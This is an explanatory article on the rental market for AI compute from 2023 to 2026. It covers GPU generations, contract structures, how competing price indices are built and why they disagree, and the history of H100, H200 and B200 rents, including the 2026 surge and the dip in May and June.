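# The AI compute shortage of the mid-2020s and what GPU prices say about overbuilding

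## What is being rented when an AI company rents compute?

"Compute" is the AI industry's word for the calculating capacity needed to train AI models and to run them when people use them. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images on screens. Much larger versions now fill AI data centres. Many companies rent GPUs instead of buying them, and pay in US dollars per GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour.

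GPU rents rose steeply during 2026, even for chips several years old, then fell back in November for some of the newest. Some investors and analysts see these changes as signs of a lasting shortage of AI capacity, while others still expect a glut. Forecasters of AI progress watch rents because spending on compute determines how much AI can be trained and used, and a given budget buys fewer GPU-hours when rents rise. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that the research institute Epoch AI studied 500 AI supercomputers and found their performance doubling every nine months, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing 1.6-fold a year.

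Haranas and Martin (2026), in *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals*, quote an example from Chris Campbell of the technology reseller World Wide Technology, in which a customer rents 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for one year at $5 per chip per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the customer is renting 8.76 million GPU-hours and owes just under $44 million (Campbell rounded it to $45 million). The price covers working machines in a building with power, cooling and a network.

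### The chips

Nvidia makes most of the GPUs in this market and names each generation after a scientist. Ampere, whose main chip is the A100, dates from 2020. Hopper followed, with the H100 and H200, and then Blackwell, with the B200 and B300. The GB200 and GB300 pair Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own general-purpose processor. They are best known in racks of 72 GPUs that work almost as one machine. The next generation, Vera Rubin, was only starting to arrive in 2026. AMD sells competing chips, and some of the big cloud companies design their own.

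A newer chip does more work in an hour, so an hour of H100 and an hour of GB300 are different goods, and their rents are not directly comparable. Older chips can remain useful after a new generation arrives. In *The Great GPU Shortage* (spring 2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis found that the largest models run best on GB300 racks, while H100s can still give the best value for training. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, the chief financial officer mentioned a new contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out.

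### Why linked GPUs are a different product

Training a large model on 10,000 GPUs means cutting the work into 10,000 pieces that depend on each other. Each GPU handles its own share of the data, or holds its own slice of the model, and after every step the GPUs have to exchange results before they can go on. Suppose a step takes one second of calculation and the exchange takes another second because the network is slow. The GPUs then spend half their time waiting, and the customer pays for 10,000 of them and gets the work of 5,000. (Real systems overlap some of the exchange with the calculation, so the loss is usually smaller.)

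This is why providers spend heavily on the cables and switches between racks. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists both InfiniBand, a specialised networking technology, and a fast form of Ethernet, with the newest equipment carrying 800 gigabits a second.

Ten thousand separate GPUs, even spread across fifty buildings, suit jobs that split into independent pieces, such as answering users' questions with a model small enough to fit on one server. But nobody can turn them into a training cluster without moving them, so a provider with many spare but scattered GPUs may have nothing to offer a customer who wants a few thousand linked ones on the same date.

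Rents for the two products can therefore move in opposite directions. In early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), Elon Musk said rents were rising sharply for large clusters with fast links and falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that did not need them. The investor Gavin Baker said companies looking for at least 1,024 GPUs could not find enough even at a premium over November prices. These size ranges overlap, so the two statements are consistent only if the network divides the market more than the number of chips does. Both men have an interest here, since Musk's company SpaceX rents out GPUs and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia.

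### Who rents from whom

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They have paid for most of the AI buildout so far, largely from their own cash flow. They use some of their GPUs for their own products and rent out others.

Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are younger companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Analysys Mason's *GPUaaS revenue will quadruple in the next 5 years* describes their early footprints as small, opportunistic and short-term. That description no longer fits the biggest of them. CoreWeave had 10 data centres with about 70 megawatts of power at the end of 2023, and 43 with more than 850 megawatts two years later.

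The largest customers are AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the leading models. The smaller customers are AI start-ups, trading firms, ordinary businesses and inference providers, which run models for other companies. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it.

These roles overlap a good deal. Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, notes that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to lease tens of billions of dollars' worth of compute from xAI, a direct competitor. Hyperscalers also sometimes rent a whole cluster from a neocloud and then rent it to a lab. The neocloud gets a customer with an excellent credit rating, and the hyperscaler keeps part of the revenue without owning the chips.

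### Short rentals, contracts and whole clusters

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by length of commitment. The firm earns money from this market by selling price data and helping labs find GPUs, but through that work it also sees private deals that outsiders rarely do.

The shortest rentals last less than three months. They include on-demand rentals, which the customer can start and stop at will, and spot rentals, which the provider can interrupt. Much of this capacity is what providers have left over. Providers usually keep their posted prices fixed for long stretches, so day-to-day changes appear in utilisation, the share of available GPU-hours that customers have taken. A posted price can stay flat while a provider goes from half empty to full, and it jumps only when the provider expects to stay full.

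Contracts of three months to about three years make up the middle of the market. Buyer and seller negotiate them privately, and the typical customers are start-ups and smaller labs.

AI labs also rent whole clusters in deals that last four or five years. A single deal often covers 50 or 100 megawatts, which SemiAnalysis equates to roughly 24,000 or 48,000 GB300 GPUs. The lab usually has a say in the cluster's design, including its storage and network. Most of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the lab must pay whether or not it uses the chips.

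Lenders are a large reason such long deals exist. Most will finance a neocloud's GPUs only against a long contract or guarantee from a company with a strong credit rating, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan backed by a commitment from Meta, while its unsecured five-year bonds yielded about 10%. For a business that borrows 70 to 80% of the cost of its chips, that gap can decide whether a project makes money.

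Most of the market's value is in contracts, and four- and five-year deals make up a very large share of what neoclouds rent out. CoreWeave's committed contracts averaged about five years at the end of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, its contract backlog had reached about $132.5 billion, against quarterly revenue of $3.66 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). The backlog equals about 36 quarters of revenue at that level, but revenue is rising fast and much of the backlog is for clusters CoreWeave has yet to deliver.

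SemiAnalysis judges that rents on one-year contracts react first when supply tightens. Customers other than the labs do much of their renting on these contracts, and large buyers turn to them when their own clusters run short. The rent on a five-year contract signed in 2024 stays at its 2024 level, and posted on-demand prices often lag the contract market.

The one-year rent is the most sensitive rent, but it is an imperfect measure of the price of compute because it came from a small part of the market and was well above what customers with long contracts paid. By July 2026, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year terms, and some of those wanted the full contract value in advance. Inference providers refused to sign for longer than a year and preferred to go without. For the GB300, Nishball and colleagues assumed $6.75 an hour in the first year of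 a portfolio of one-year rentals, against about $4.00 on a six-year fixed contract. Part of that gap compensates the owner for the risk that rents will be lower when the year is up.

### Why rents can swing so widely

A GPU owner cannot store an unused hour and sell it next month, just as a hotel cannot sell last night's empty room. By the time a chip is installed, the owner has already spent most of the money, and the remaining costs are power, hosting and staff. If there are more GPUs than customers, owners do better to accept any rent above these running costs than to leave chips idle, so rents can fall a long way before owners start switching machines off.

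When every GPU is taken, extra customers cannot get extra chips, so the rent rises until some customers drop out. SemiAnalysis thinks rents could rise a lot before that happens, because it estimates that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost. That figure is a guess from a firm of enthusiastic users, but the argument seems broadly right, because customers who earn a lot from a GPU-hour will not drop out over a modest increase.

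Long contracts make the swings larger. In an imaginary market of one million GPUs, 900,000 are tied up for years. If demand grows by 3%, or 30,000 GPUs, all of that growth falls on the 100,000 GPUs still open to new customers, where it amounts to 30%. Renewals can shrink the open part further. In early 2026 labs were renewing their H100 and H200 clusters, which kept those chips from coming back to the market. Subletting was about the only quick source of extra supply, and SemiAnalysis had heard of customers dividing up their clusters to sublet them.

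New capacity takes much longer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and permits, estimates that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, though GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch's range as just over a year to about 3.6 years. Once a building has a finished roof, Epoch AI by default allows another 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network, and longer if power or cooling is late.

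Large sites also open in phases. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would start its first phase in March 2026 and reach full operation only in September 2027. It also estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, one of the 100-megawatt clusters that labs rent costs about $4.4 billion.

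Capacity can arrive late even when a company has the money and a signed customer. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 CoreWeave cut its planned capital spending for that year from at least $20 billion to between $12 billion and $14 billion, after an outside developer fell behind schedule on a data centre. The customer agreed to wait. A shortage of chips or loans can also delay a project. The GPUs that come online in a given month therefore depend mostly on decisions companies made a year or more earlier, when rents may have been quite different.

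### Overbuilding and underbuilding

Whether there is "too much" capacity depends on whether the chips earn their full cost over their lives. Full cost is the rent needed to cover running a GPU, recover its purchase price over its working life and earn a normal return on the money invested. Overbuilding means building so much capacity that rents over its life don't cover full cost, and underbuilding means building so little that rents stay above the full cost of adding more.

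Neither definition mentions idle chips, so an industry could be badly overbuilt with every GPU in use. Suppose a GPU has a full cost of $3 an hour, including its purchase, and a running cost of $1. If the rent falls to $2, the owner keeps the chip running because the rent still more than covers the running cost. The chip is busy around the clock, but its owner is slowly losing money on the purchase. Switching it off makes sense only if the rent falls below $1.

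Idle chips are also weak evidence of overbuilding. A GPU may be idle because its network is unfinished, or because an on-demand provider keeps spares for sudden requests. Under a take-or-pay contract, a lab can leave chips idle while the owner still collects the full rent. Timing also matters, because a chip that earned $5 an hour for its first two years can later earn less than $3 an hour and still cover its full cost.

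It is hard to tell from one quarter's accounts whether CoreWeave has overbuilt. In August 2026 the company described its near-term capacity as "effectively sold out", but it also reported a quarterly net loss of $626 million, after $640 million in interest. It says that the spending comes first, and that a typical five-year contract repays the loan for its chips within the term, so any later rental is extra profit. If that holds, the losses are the result of growing quickly and CoreWeave has not overbuilt. But if the contracts turn out to pay too little, it has overbuilt even with every GPU rented.

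## How are GPU rents measured, and why do the indices disagree?

Companies negotiate most GPU rentals in private, and no exchange records them all, so several firms estimate the going rent and publish it as an index, a single figure in dollars per GPU-hour. Some firms collect prices from completed deals or from the people who made them, and others use the prices that providers advertise. Two indices for the same chip can be 30% apart in the same week, and in spring 2026 some indices rose while others fell.

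### Indices built from deals

SemiAnalysis publishes a monthly index of rents on one-year H100 contracts. It surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers, and checks their answers against transaction data and deals it helps arrange. The index reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which leaves out the cheapest and most expensive quarters of prices. The price table in the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a range of $2.00 to $2.70 for March 2026, and the firm's headline rent of $2.35 for that month is the midpoint. If each reported price counts once, a contract for 64 GPUs affects the range as much as a contract for 6,400.

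These rents assume that the customer pays 25% in advance. Renting one H100 for a year at $2.35 an hour costs about $20,600, so the customer pays roughly $5,100 up front. A customer who pays nothing in advance would probably pay a higher rent.

Ornn, a company that builds financial markets for compute, bases its index on recorded rentals instead of a survey. The exchange group ICE (2026), which plans futures contracts that settle on the index, says it tracks spot prices and uses only completed transactions. The index has separate series for the H100, H200, B200 and RTX 5090 (a gaming card). The price of a completed rental is better evidence than an advertised price because somebody paid it. But spot rentals are a small part of the market, and their price is a poor guide to the rent on a five-year contract.

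Compute Desk, which also sells price data, averages privately negotiated deals across regions and contract types. Its *What does a B300 cost?* (2026) compares those deals with neoclouds' advertised rents. In April 2026, B200 rents averaged $3.82 in private deals, 27% below the advertised average of $5.24. B300 rents averaged $4.03 in private deals, 22% below the advertised $5.20. Part of the gap is probably a discount for size or commitment, since the private deals were larger.

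In the same data, the B300, the newer and better chip, switched between costing more and costing less than the B200 four times in about two months. Compute Desk concludes that buyers and sellers don't know what the chips are worth, because buyers can't see what others paid. That may be right, but the switching is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because an average that mixes six-month European deals with one-year American ones will jump around even if every buyer knows every price. Compute Desk warns that its averages depend on which deals closed.

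### Advertised prices and blended indices

Advertised prices are much easier to collect. GPU Markets, a small publisher, takes the median of the rents on providers' public price feeds at 00:30 UTC each day. Its *Methodology* states that this leaves out negotiated contracts. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) takes the median price at each provider and then the median across providers, so a provider with hundreds of listings counts no more than a provider with one. In early November 2026 the on-demand medians were $3.92 for the H100 and $7.99 for the B200.

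*CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft by the financial index company CF Benchmarks, gives unusually detailed rules for an hourly index of on-demand H100 rents. The index covers 15 named providers and excludes hyperscalers. Every advertised price gets equal weight, except that no provider can account for more than 25% of the total.

Rules like these can change the measured price a lot. Suppose one provider has 60 listings at $2 and ten others have four listings each at $3. The plain average of the 100 listings is $2.40. With the 25% cap, the large provider's share falls from 60% to 25%, and the average becomes $2.75. Sarı's method gives $3, because ten of the eleven providers charge $3.

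Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily H100 index that draws on 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and adjusts for differences between H100 set-ups. According to an unofficial guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, the index tracks hyperscalers separately from neoclouds and open marketplaces. The large sample reduces random error, but the index could still overstate what customers pay because advertised prices omit discounts that never appear on the platforms.

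SemiAnalysis also has an hourly composite index for each of the A100, H100 and B200. Each index takes at most one price per provider per hour, drawn from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and comparison services, and gives hyperscalers more weight. The H100 index also includes survey data on contracts, which SemiAnalysis blends in gradually so that a new survey doesn't make the index jump. The B200 index has no survey data, so a gap between the two can reflect the difference in method as well as the difference between chips.

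Platts, the S&P Global service known for pricing oil, gas and power, began publishing GPU compute prices on 1 December 2026. 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, reports 16 daily prices for four chips (H100, H200, B200 and B300). Each chip is priced for on-demand and interruptible use, in dollars per GPU-hour and per million output tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model produces. If a GPU costs $4 an hour and produces two million tokens an hour, the price per million tokens is $2. That price can fall when better software produces more tokens an hour, even if the rent stays at $4.

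### Why list prices stay flat and then jump

On-demand providers usually leave their posted prices alone unless they have too many idle GPUs or expect to stay full. For example, a provider with 1,000 H100s at $3 an hour might rent out 600 of them in October and 950 in January. Demand has grown by 58%, but the price hasn't changed. If the provider then fills up in February and raises the price to $3.75, a price chart will show a sudden 25% jump even though demand had been growing for months. This is why SemiAnalysis treats utilisation as the better short-run signal in the on-demand market.

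Something similar happened to the H100. SemiAnalysis recorded the same on-demand range, $2.20 to $3.00, every month from October 2025 to January 2026, then listed it as "Sold Out" in February. SemiAnalysis's composite also barely moved, from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March, while the midpoint of its one-year contract index rose by 38%. Anyone watching only the composite would have missed the tightening.

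Utilisation is also a limited signal of demand, because it can't exceed 100%. Once every GPU is taken, extra demand appears in waiting times and contract rents. Providers' stock pages are a rather poor substitute for utilisation data. On 5 November 2026 Sarı found that providers marked 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings as available, but a listing might stand for one GPU or a thousand, and some providers don't report their stock.

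Safeguards against bad data can add to the delay. CF Benchmarks would drop a provider whose average price changes by more than 33% from its last accepted figure, and readmit it only when its price is within 30% of the median. Suppose all the providers charge $3 and one raises its price to $4.20. That provider would be dropped, and at that price it couldn't return until the others' median reached about $3.23. The rule is meant to catch errors such as mistyped prices, but when real prices move in large steps, it could also remove the first providers to react.

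### The H100 in October 2026

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two figures from the same week. An index of completed neocloud rentals was $2.74 an hour on 16 October, while the median advertised on-demand rent was $3.53, or 29% more. The article names neither index, but its descriptions of their methods suggest why the figures differ.

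The lower figure is what customers paid, so it includes any discounts. It also gives larger rentals more weight. Suppose one customer rents 1,000 GPUs at $2.50 and 20 customers rent eight GPUs each at $3.50. The average weighted by number of GPUs is $2.64, while the median deal is $3.50 because 20 of the 21 customers paid that. Weighting alone could produce a gap as large as the one in October, even if every provider charged its advertised price.

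The advertised figure came from 36 listings at 34 providers, so a tiny provider counted about as much as a very large one. It was also provisional, because the week wasn't over. Advertised-price trackers also differ from one another. Sarı's median H100 price in early November was $3.92, 11% above the October figure. Some of that difference may be a real increase over three weeks. The rest could come from a different set of providers or from mixing versions of the H100.

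### The B200 in April and December 2026

The B200 has more measures to compare. The investor Tunguz reported Ornn's index at $4.95 in late April 2026, and GPU Markets had its own figure for mid-April.

| Measure | B200 rent per hour | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Desk, private deals | $3.82 | April average, mixed terms and regions |
| Ornn's index, as reported by Tunguz | $4.95 | Completed spot rentals, late April |
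| Compute Desk, advertised | $5.24 | Neoclouds' listed rents, April |
| GPU Markets | $5.88 | Median of advertised rents, mid-April |

The highest figure is 54% above the lowest. The order is roughly what you would expect from the methods, with negotiated deals lowest and advertised rents highest. Rents were also changing quickly that month, so some of the gap between the two middle figures may exist because they were measured on different dates.

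In early December, B200 prices on four indices ranged from $6.62 to $8.92, a gap of 35%. Most of this gap could come from how the indices treat hyperscalers, which can be very expensive. In the spring, SemiAnalysis heard of customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 spot capacity at Amazon. If neoclouds charged $6.50 on average and hyperscalers charged $11, an index of neoclouds alone would read $6.50, and an index that gave hyperscalers half the total weight would read $8.75. SemiAnalysis keeps its exact weights private, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the real gap comes from this difference.

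The type of rental could matter just as much. Sarı found that interruptible rentals of the newest group of chips cost about 46% less than on-demand rentals of the same chip from the same provider. An index that includes even a modest share of interruptible rentals will be well below one that leaves them out. So the range in December is compatible with every customer having paid a sensible price for what they got, and it doesn't mean that three of the four indices were wrong.

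### When spot fell and contracts rose

GPU Markets' *Decomposing the B200 curve* (2026) reports that the advertised spot rent of a B200 fell from about $6.66 to $5.88 between mid-March and mid-April 2026. It had fallen 28% in six months, while SemiAnalysis's H100 rent on one-year contracts rose 38% over roughly the same period.

GPU Markets considers three explanations. New supply could have pushed rents down, demand could have weakened, or customers could have moved from the open market into long contracts. It chooses the last, because in the first two cases contract rents should have fallen as well. To separate supply from demand it also fits an equation to 120 trading days of prices:

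log(price) = α + β·log(supply) + γ·log(demand) + error

Here β and γ measure how strongly the price varies with supply and demand, and the error term is the variation that supply and demand don't explain. GPU Markets attributes less than a tenth of the fall in price to supply.

The regression deserves little weight. It measures demand by CoreWeave's order book, which the company reports once a quarter, so it compares 120 days of prices with only two or three readings of demand. GPU Markets says that slower growth in CoreWeave's new contracts contributed most to its result, but those contracts should have grown faster if customers were moving into long contracts. The rise in contract rents is still decent evidence against weak demand, although it comes from a different chip.

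Ornn's index is a better comparison because it covers the same chip and short rentals. Tunguz reports that it rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, while advertised B200 rents were falling. The gap between the two measures shrank from more than $4 to about $1. The simplest explanation is that advertised rents started far above what customers were paying and fell as actual rents rose. A change in the mix of deals may have exaggerated such a steep rise, but the fall in advertised rents was still poor evidence of a glut.

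### Who makes the indices

Like SemiAnalysis, the index maker Silicon Data is tied to other business in the market it measures. Its head, Carmen Li, said in WEKA's *What It Actually Costs to Run Intelligence at Scale* that she also runs Compute Exchange, a marketplace for GPU contracts.

Ornn's index and trading are the most closely connected. Ornn built the index, the contracts that pay out on it and the venue where they trade, as its investor Galaxy describes approvingly in *Backing Ornn*. An interview with Ornn's co-founder on theCUBE also covers its market-making, or standing ready to buy and sell so that others can trade. In *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy*, Ornn promises an index that resists manipulation.

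A broker gains when customers feel they must hurry, and a trader can gain when an index moves, though none of this shows that any of these firms has skewed an index. It is reasonable to trust an index more if its rules are public and others can reproduce the figure.

### Reading an index

Rents are comparable only if they are for the same version of the same chip. The H100 comes as an SXM module, which has fast links to the other GPUs in its server, or as a plug-in PCIe card, and some trackers combine the two. Even at the same moment, rents for one model can vary widely. Sarı found on-demand H200s at $2.09 an hour from one provider and $13.78 from Microsoft, though the two offers differed in set-up and availability.

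Rents are comparable only if the contracts are also the same length, because the discount for longer contracts varies. In January 2026, one-year H100 contracts were much cheaper than on-demand rentals. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by April, Silicon Data had found that long contracts were not always cheaper, because some customers would pay extra to secure future capacity.

Prices from completed deals are better evidence than advertised prices, especially in a shortage, when the advertised machine may be impossible to rent. If only advertised prices are available, their direction over a year is more informative than their level or a single month's change.

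Finally, the sample should stay constant. Suppose five providers charge $2, $2.50, $3, $3.50 and $4. If the two cheapest sell out and a tracker removes them, the median rises from $3 to $3.50 although nobody has raised a price. In Sarı's data, the median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, but much of the increase came from expensive new chips joining the sample. The group consists of the B200, the B300, AMD's MI300X and the RTX 5090. Neither the B300 nor the RTX 5090 was on sale in October 2024, and the B200 was barely reaching customers. A fairer comparison would follow the same chip at the same providers on both dates.

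## How have GPU rents moved since 2023?

H100 rents were very high in 2023, fell for about two years and began to rise again in late 2025. In 2026 B200 and H200 rents more than doubled, with a sharp dip in May and June. No public index covers the whole period. SemiAnalysis has tracked contract rents since 2023 but shows the full history only to its clients, so the earliest figures come from people who were in the market then. Those figures are rough but good enough to show the size of the swings.

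### The shortage of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and investors then put billions of dollars into start-ups that wanted to train their own models. Most of these start-ups wanted H100s, and deliveries ran months late. Eugene Cheah, who co-founded the inference provider Featherless.AI, recalls in the October 2024 essay *$2 H100s* that H100 rents started at about $4.70 an hour and passed $8 as founders raced to train a model before their next round of fundraising.

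At $4.70 an hour, an H100 rented around the clock earns about $41,000 a year. Cheah puts the cost of buying one and installing it in a data centre at about $50,000, so an owner could recover that cost in about 15 months, ignoring electricity. Providers also pushed customers into contracts of three to five years at more than $4 an hour, and typically wanted at least half the money upfront.

For most of 2023, Cheah writes, it felt as if rents would stay above $4.70 an hour forever. Nvidia's marketing projected $4 an hour over four years. But by early 2024, several providers were charging about $2.85. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), writing for SemiAnalysis, point out that the firm had correctly predicted in December 2023 that the rental market would cool.

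### The fall of 2024 and 2025

By August 2024 Cheah could find H100s for $1 to $2 an hour, but only in small numbers that owners auctioned for a few days or weeks. The essay's summary therefore compares two different products when it describes a fall from $8 to $2. Cheah expected big clusters with fast networks to keep renting for $2.90 or more. Ordinary on-demand rents were also falling. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), published in early October, reported "meaningful declines" within the previous month.

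Cheah's explanation starts in 2023, when many start-ups committed to renting H100s for years. Some received their machines at least six months late. Once the start-ups had trained their models or given up, they resold the hours they no longer needed. They had already spent the money, so they could undercut the regular providers.

Demand for mid-sized clusters also shrank. Meta and others had released good models that anyone could download, and companies could adapt these instead of training their own from scratch. Cheah estimates that adapting a model usually takes four servers or fewer, while training even a fairly small one takes at least 16. Cheah also counted fewer than 50 teams in the world that wanted 16 or more H100 servers, and more than 50 clusters of that size. The largest labs, which might have filled them, were building their own. These are one person's estimates, but they explain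 why rents could fall so far while interest in AI was still growing.

Rents fell in China too. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* (2024) reports that monthly H100 rents fell from between $16,800 and $25,200 early in the year to about $10,500. These are almost certainly prices for a server of eight cards, although the article describes them as prices per card, which would mean more than $14 an hour even after the fall. For an eight-card server, they would mean a fall from between $2.90 and $4.30 per GPU-hour to about $1.80, close to what Cheah found elsewhere.

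The experts in the KrASIA article blamed the fall in rents on AI companies waiting for Blackwell, which promised cheaper computing, and on Chinese investors building large data centres before finding anyone to use them. One industry veteran thought the fall was natural, because rents on a typical computing chip drop by about 80% over five years. An analyst expected that rents wouldn't steady for at least six months and would drop further once the GB200 arrived.

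Cheah's advice was "Don't buy H100s." Cheah calculated that a newly bought H100 would lose money over five years if its rent started below $1.65. Cheah had some interest in the outcome, since an inference provider benefits from cheap GPUs, but the advice held up well for a year. In March 2025 Patel and colleagues called GPU rental a buyers' market, especially for Hopper chips. In June 2025 Amazon cut the price of its H100 servers by 44%, according to *NVIDIA H100 News 2026* (2026) by Spheron, which competes with Amazon in renting out GPUs. Hyperscalers had been charging far more than neoclouds, so the cut was probably in large part a late response to earlier price falls at neoclouds.

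The one-year H100 rent tracked by SemiAnalysis reached its low of $1.70 in October 2025. That was only five cents above Cheah's break-even figure, and the chip was much older by then. Anyone who ignored Cheah and bought H100s in late 2024 probably had a poor first year.

Latent Space, the newsletter that published Cheah's essay, revisited it in March 2026. *H100 prices are melting UP* (2026) says the essay was right at the time but the slump did not last. It places the bottom of the market after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model, in January 2025. SemiAnalysis puts the low nine months later. Both could be right, because prices for short rentals and one-year contracts can reach their lows at different times.

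### What observers expected of Hopper

Until late 2025, most people in the industry expected Hopper rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. If a new chip does three times the work of an H100 and rents for $3, a customer who can choose freely will pay no more than $1 for the H100, however well it still runs. SemiAnalysis recalls that financial analysts criticised any cloud company that spread the cost of its GPUs over six years, because they doubted the chips would earn much for that long. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that big technology companies were inflating their profits by spreading out costs in this way.

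Some commentators were still making the case after rents had started rising. In December 2025 the infrastructure company Introl reported a 64% fall in H100 rents "as supply catches demand". Introl's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* also gives $1.65 as the rent at which owners can't recover their investment and $2.85 as the rent needed to beat the stock market, the same figures Cheah gave 14 months earlier. The 64% fall may well describe the previous two years accurately, but it was a poor predictor of rents over the next few months.

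The expectation failed because Blackwell chips were hard to get. A B200's low cost per calculation doesn't help a company that needs compute in February if the chip is sold out until the summer, so the H100 has little competition. *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market*, a blog post from the GPU lender USD.AI, describes operators who waited in vain for Blackwell to make H100s easier to get. Amazon cut its H100 prices in 2025 but later raised its list price for the H200 by 15%.

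### From $1.70 to $2.35

SemiAnalysis's one-year H100 rent passed $2 in late January 2026 and reached $2.35 in March. In its commentary, the firm described a steeper climb than its index shows, reporting a rise of 15 to 20% between the end of January and mid-to-late February and expecting a similar rise by the end of March. Two such rises from $2 would bring the rent to at least $2.65, near the top of the firm's range for March and well above the midpoint. The commentary may have reflected the most recent quotes, which an index of a whole month's deals would partly miss.

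Some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the same rent they had agreed two or three years earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. Its founder, Dylan Patel, said that H100s were worth more than they had been three years before, and Latent Space cites him with approval. His remark makes more sense as a claim about what the chip can produce than about its rent, since $2.35 is half of the $4.70 that Cheah remembers from 2023. Better models and software get more useful work out of the same H100, as Latent Space also argues.

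The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used Silicon Data's figures to show that H100 and A100 rents were both rising in early 2026, which its *Charts of the Week* treats as evidence that the industry was not oversupplying compute. The firm invests in AI companies, so it was not a neutral judge. SemiAnalysis concluded that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall. Both conclusions held up through October.

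### The B200 surge of March and April

B200 rents rose sharply later. They fell in the autumn of 2025 as new supply arrived, then Ornn's index jumped from $2.31 to $4.95 between early March and late April 2026.

Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, links the jumps to new AI models. B200 rents had risen with or after every major release since September 2025, and Tunguz argues that the newest models need Blackwell's larger memory. The timing is weak evidence, because AI labs release major models so often that almost any jump will fall close to a release.

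The H200's rent also rose, by at least 55% in under two months. Tunguz notes that the gap between B200 and H200 rents had widened from a low of $0.28 to $1.80, and takes this as a sign that older chips were losing value. If the gap was at least $0.28 in early March, the H200 cost no more than $2.03 then. The $1.80 gap puts it at about $3.15 in late April, and three weeks later it briefly cost more than the B200.

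Tunguz forecast that B200 rents would settle above $5 for the summer, which proved right except for a few weeks in June. He also forecast that contract rents would follow spot rents by about 90 days. The second forecast is doubtful because one-year H100 rents had been rising for months before the B200's spot rent moved.

### The dip of May and June

In late May, posts and articles began to report a collapse in H200 rents. Thierry Borgeat, an analyst at the investment firm Arvy, wrote on 28 May that the rent had fallen from $7 to $4 in three weeks. *More Tales From Nvidia* (Kass, 2026) reprinted the post the next day, and BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* repeated the figures beside a chart from Ornn.

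The fall was real, but its size and timing are uncertain. In a 17 May post about the neocloud Nebius, Ren (2026) put the H200's spot rent at $6.40, up 29% overnight from just under $5. If Ren and Borgeat used the same index, the rent can't have fallen steadily from $7 over the three weeks to 28 May. It either peaked twice, or peaked after 17 May and fell to $4 in less than two weeks. A drop from at least $6.40 to about $4 seems safe to assume, but the $7 peak rests on Borgeat's post.

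The H200's rent had roughly doubled in three weeks and then lost most of that gain. At about $4, it was still 27% higher than in late April, a comparison that reports of a collapse also left out.

The B200's rent kept rising for a few more days, reaching $6.11 on 30 May, then fell 31% to $4.22 by 21 June. The Miami Herald's *Prediction markets are betting against Nvidia's chip prices* gives both figures, and TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) gives the same peak. Both articles took their numbers from a CNBC report that cited Ornn, so they are not independent confirmation, but Ornn is the right source because it makes the index. At $4.22, the B200 was 15% cheaper to rent than in late April and 83% more expensive than in early March.

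H100 rents fell only slightly, at least at first. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) reports that an Ornn contract whose value depends on H100 rents reached a record of $2.94 on 25 May, then fell by between 3 and 9%.

BeInCrypto, citing Ornn, said the H200 fell because customers willing to pay a premium were moving to Blackwell and the supply of Hopper chips was returning to normal. This account fitted the facts for about a week, but it doesn't explain why the H100, also a Hopper chip, lost so little, or why the B200 then fell by nearly a third. The finance professor Seoyoung Kim, quoted by CNBC, stressed that buyers didn't know how much compute they would need and that suppliers didn't know how much to stock. That uncertainty helps explain why rents swing, but not why they fell in June.

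The most likely cause is that the spot market is small, so a few customers with an urgent need can push the rent up by 29% in a night. The rent drops again when those customers have what they need, or when some owners see $6 and offer their spare machines. Nobody has published the individual deals that would prove this. But if demand for compute in general had weakened, contract rents should have fallen too, and the evidence from that summer suggests they didn't.

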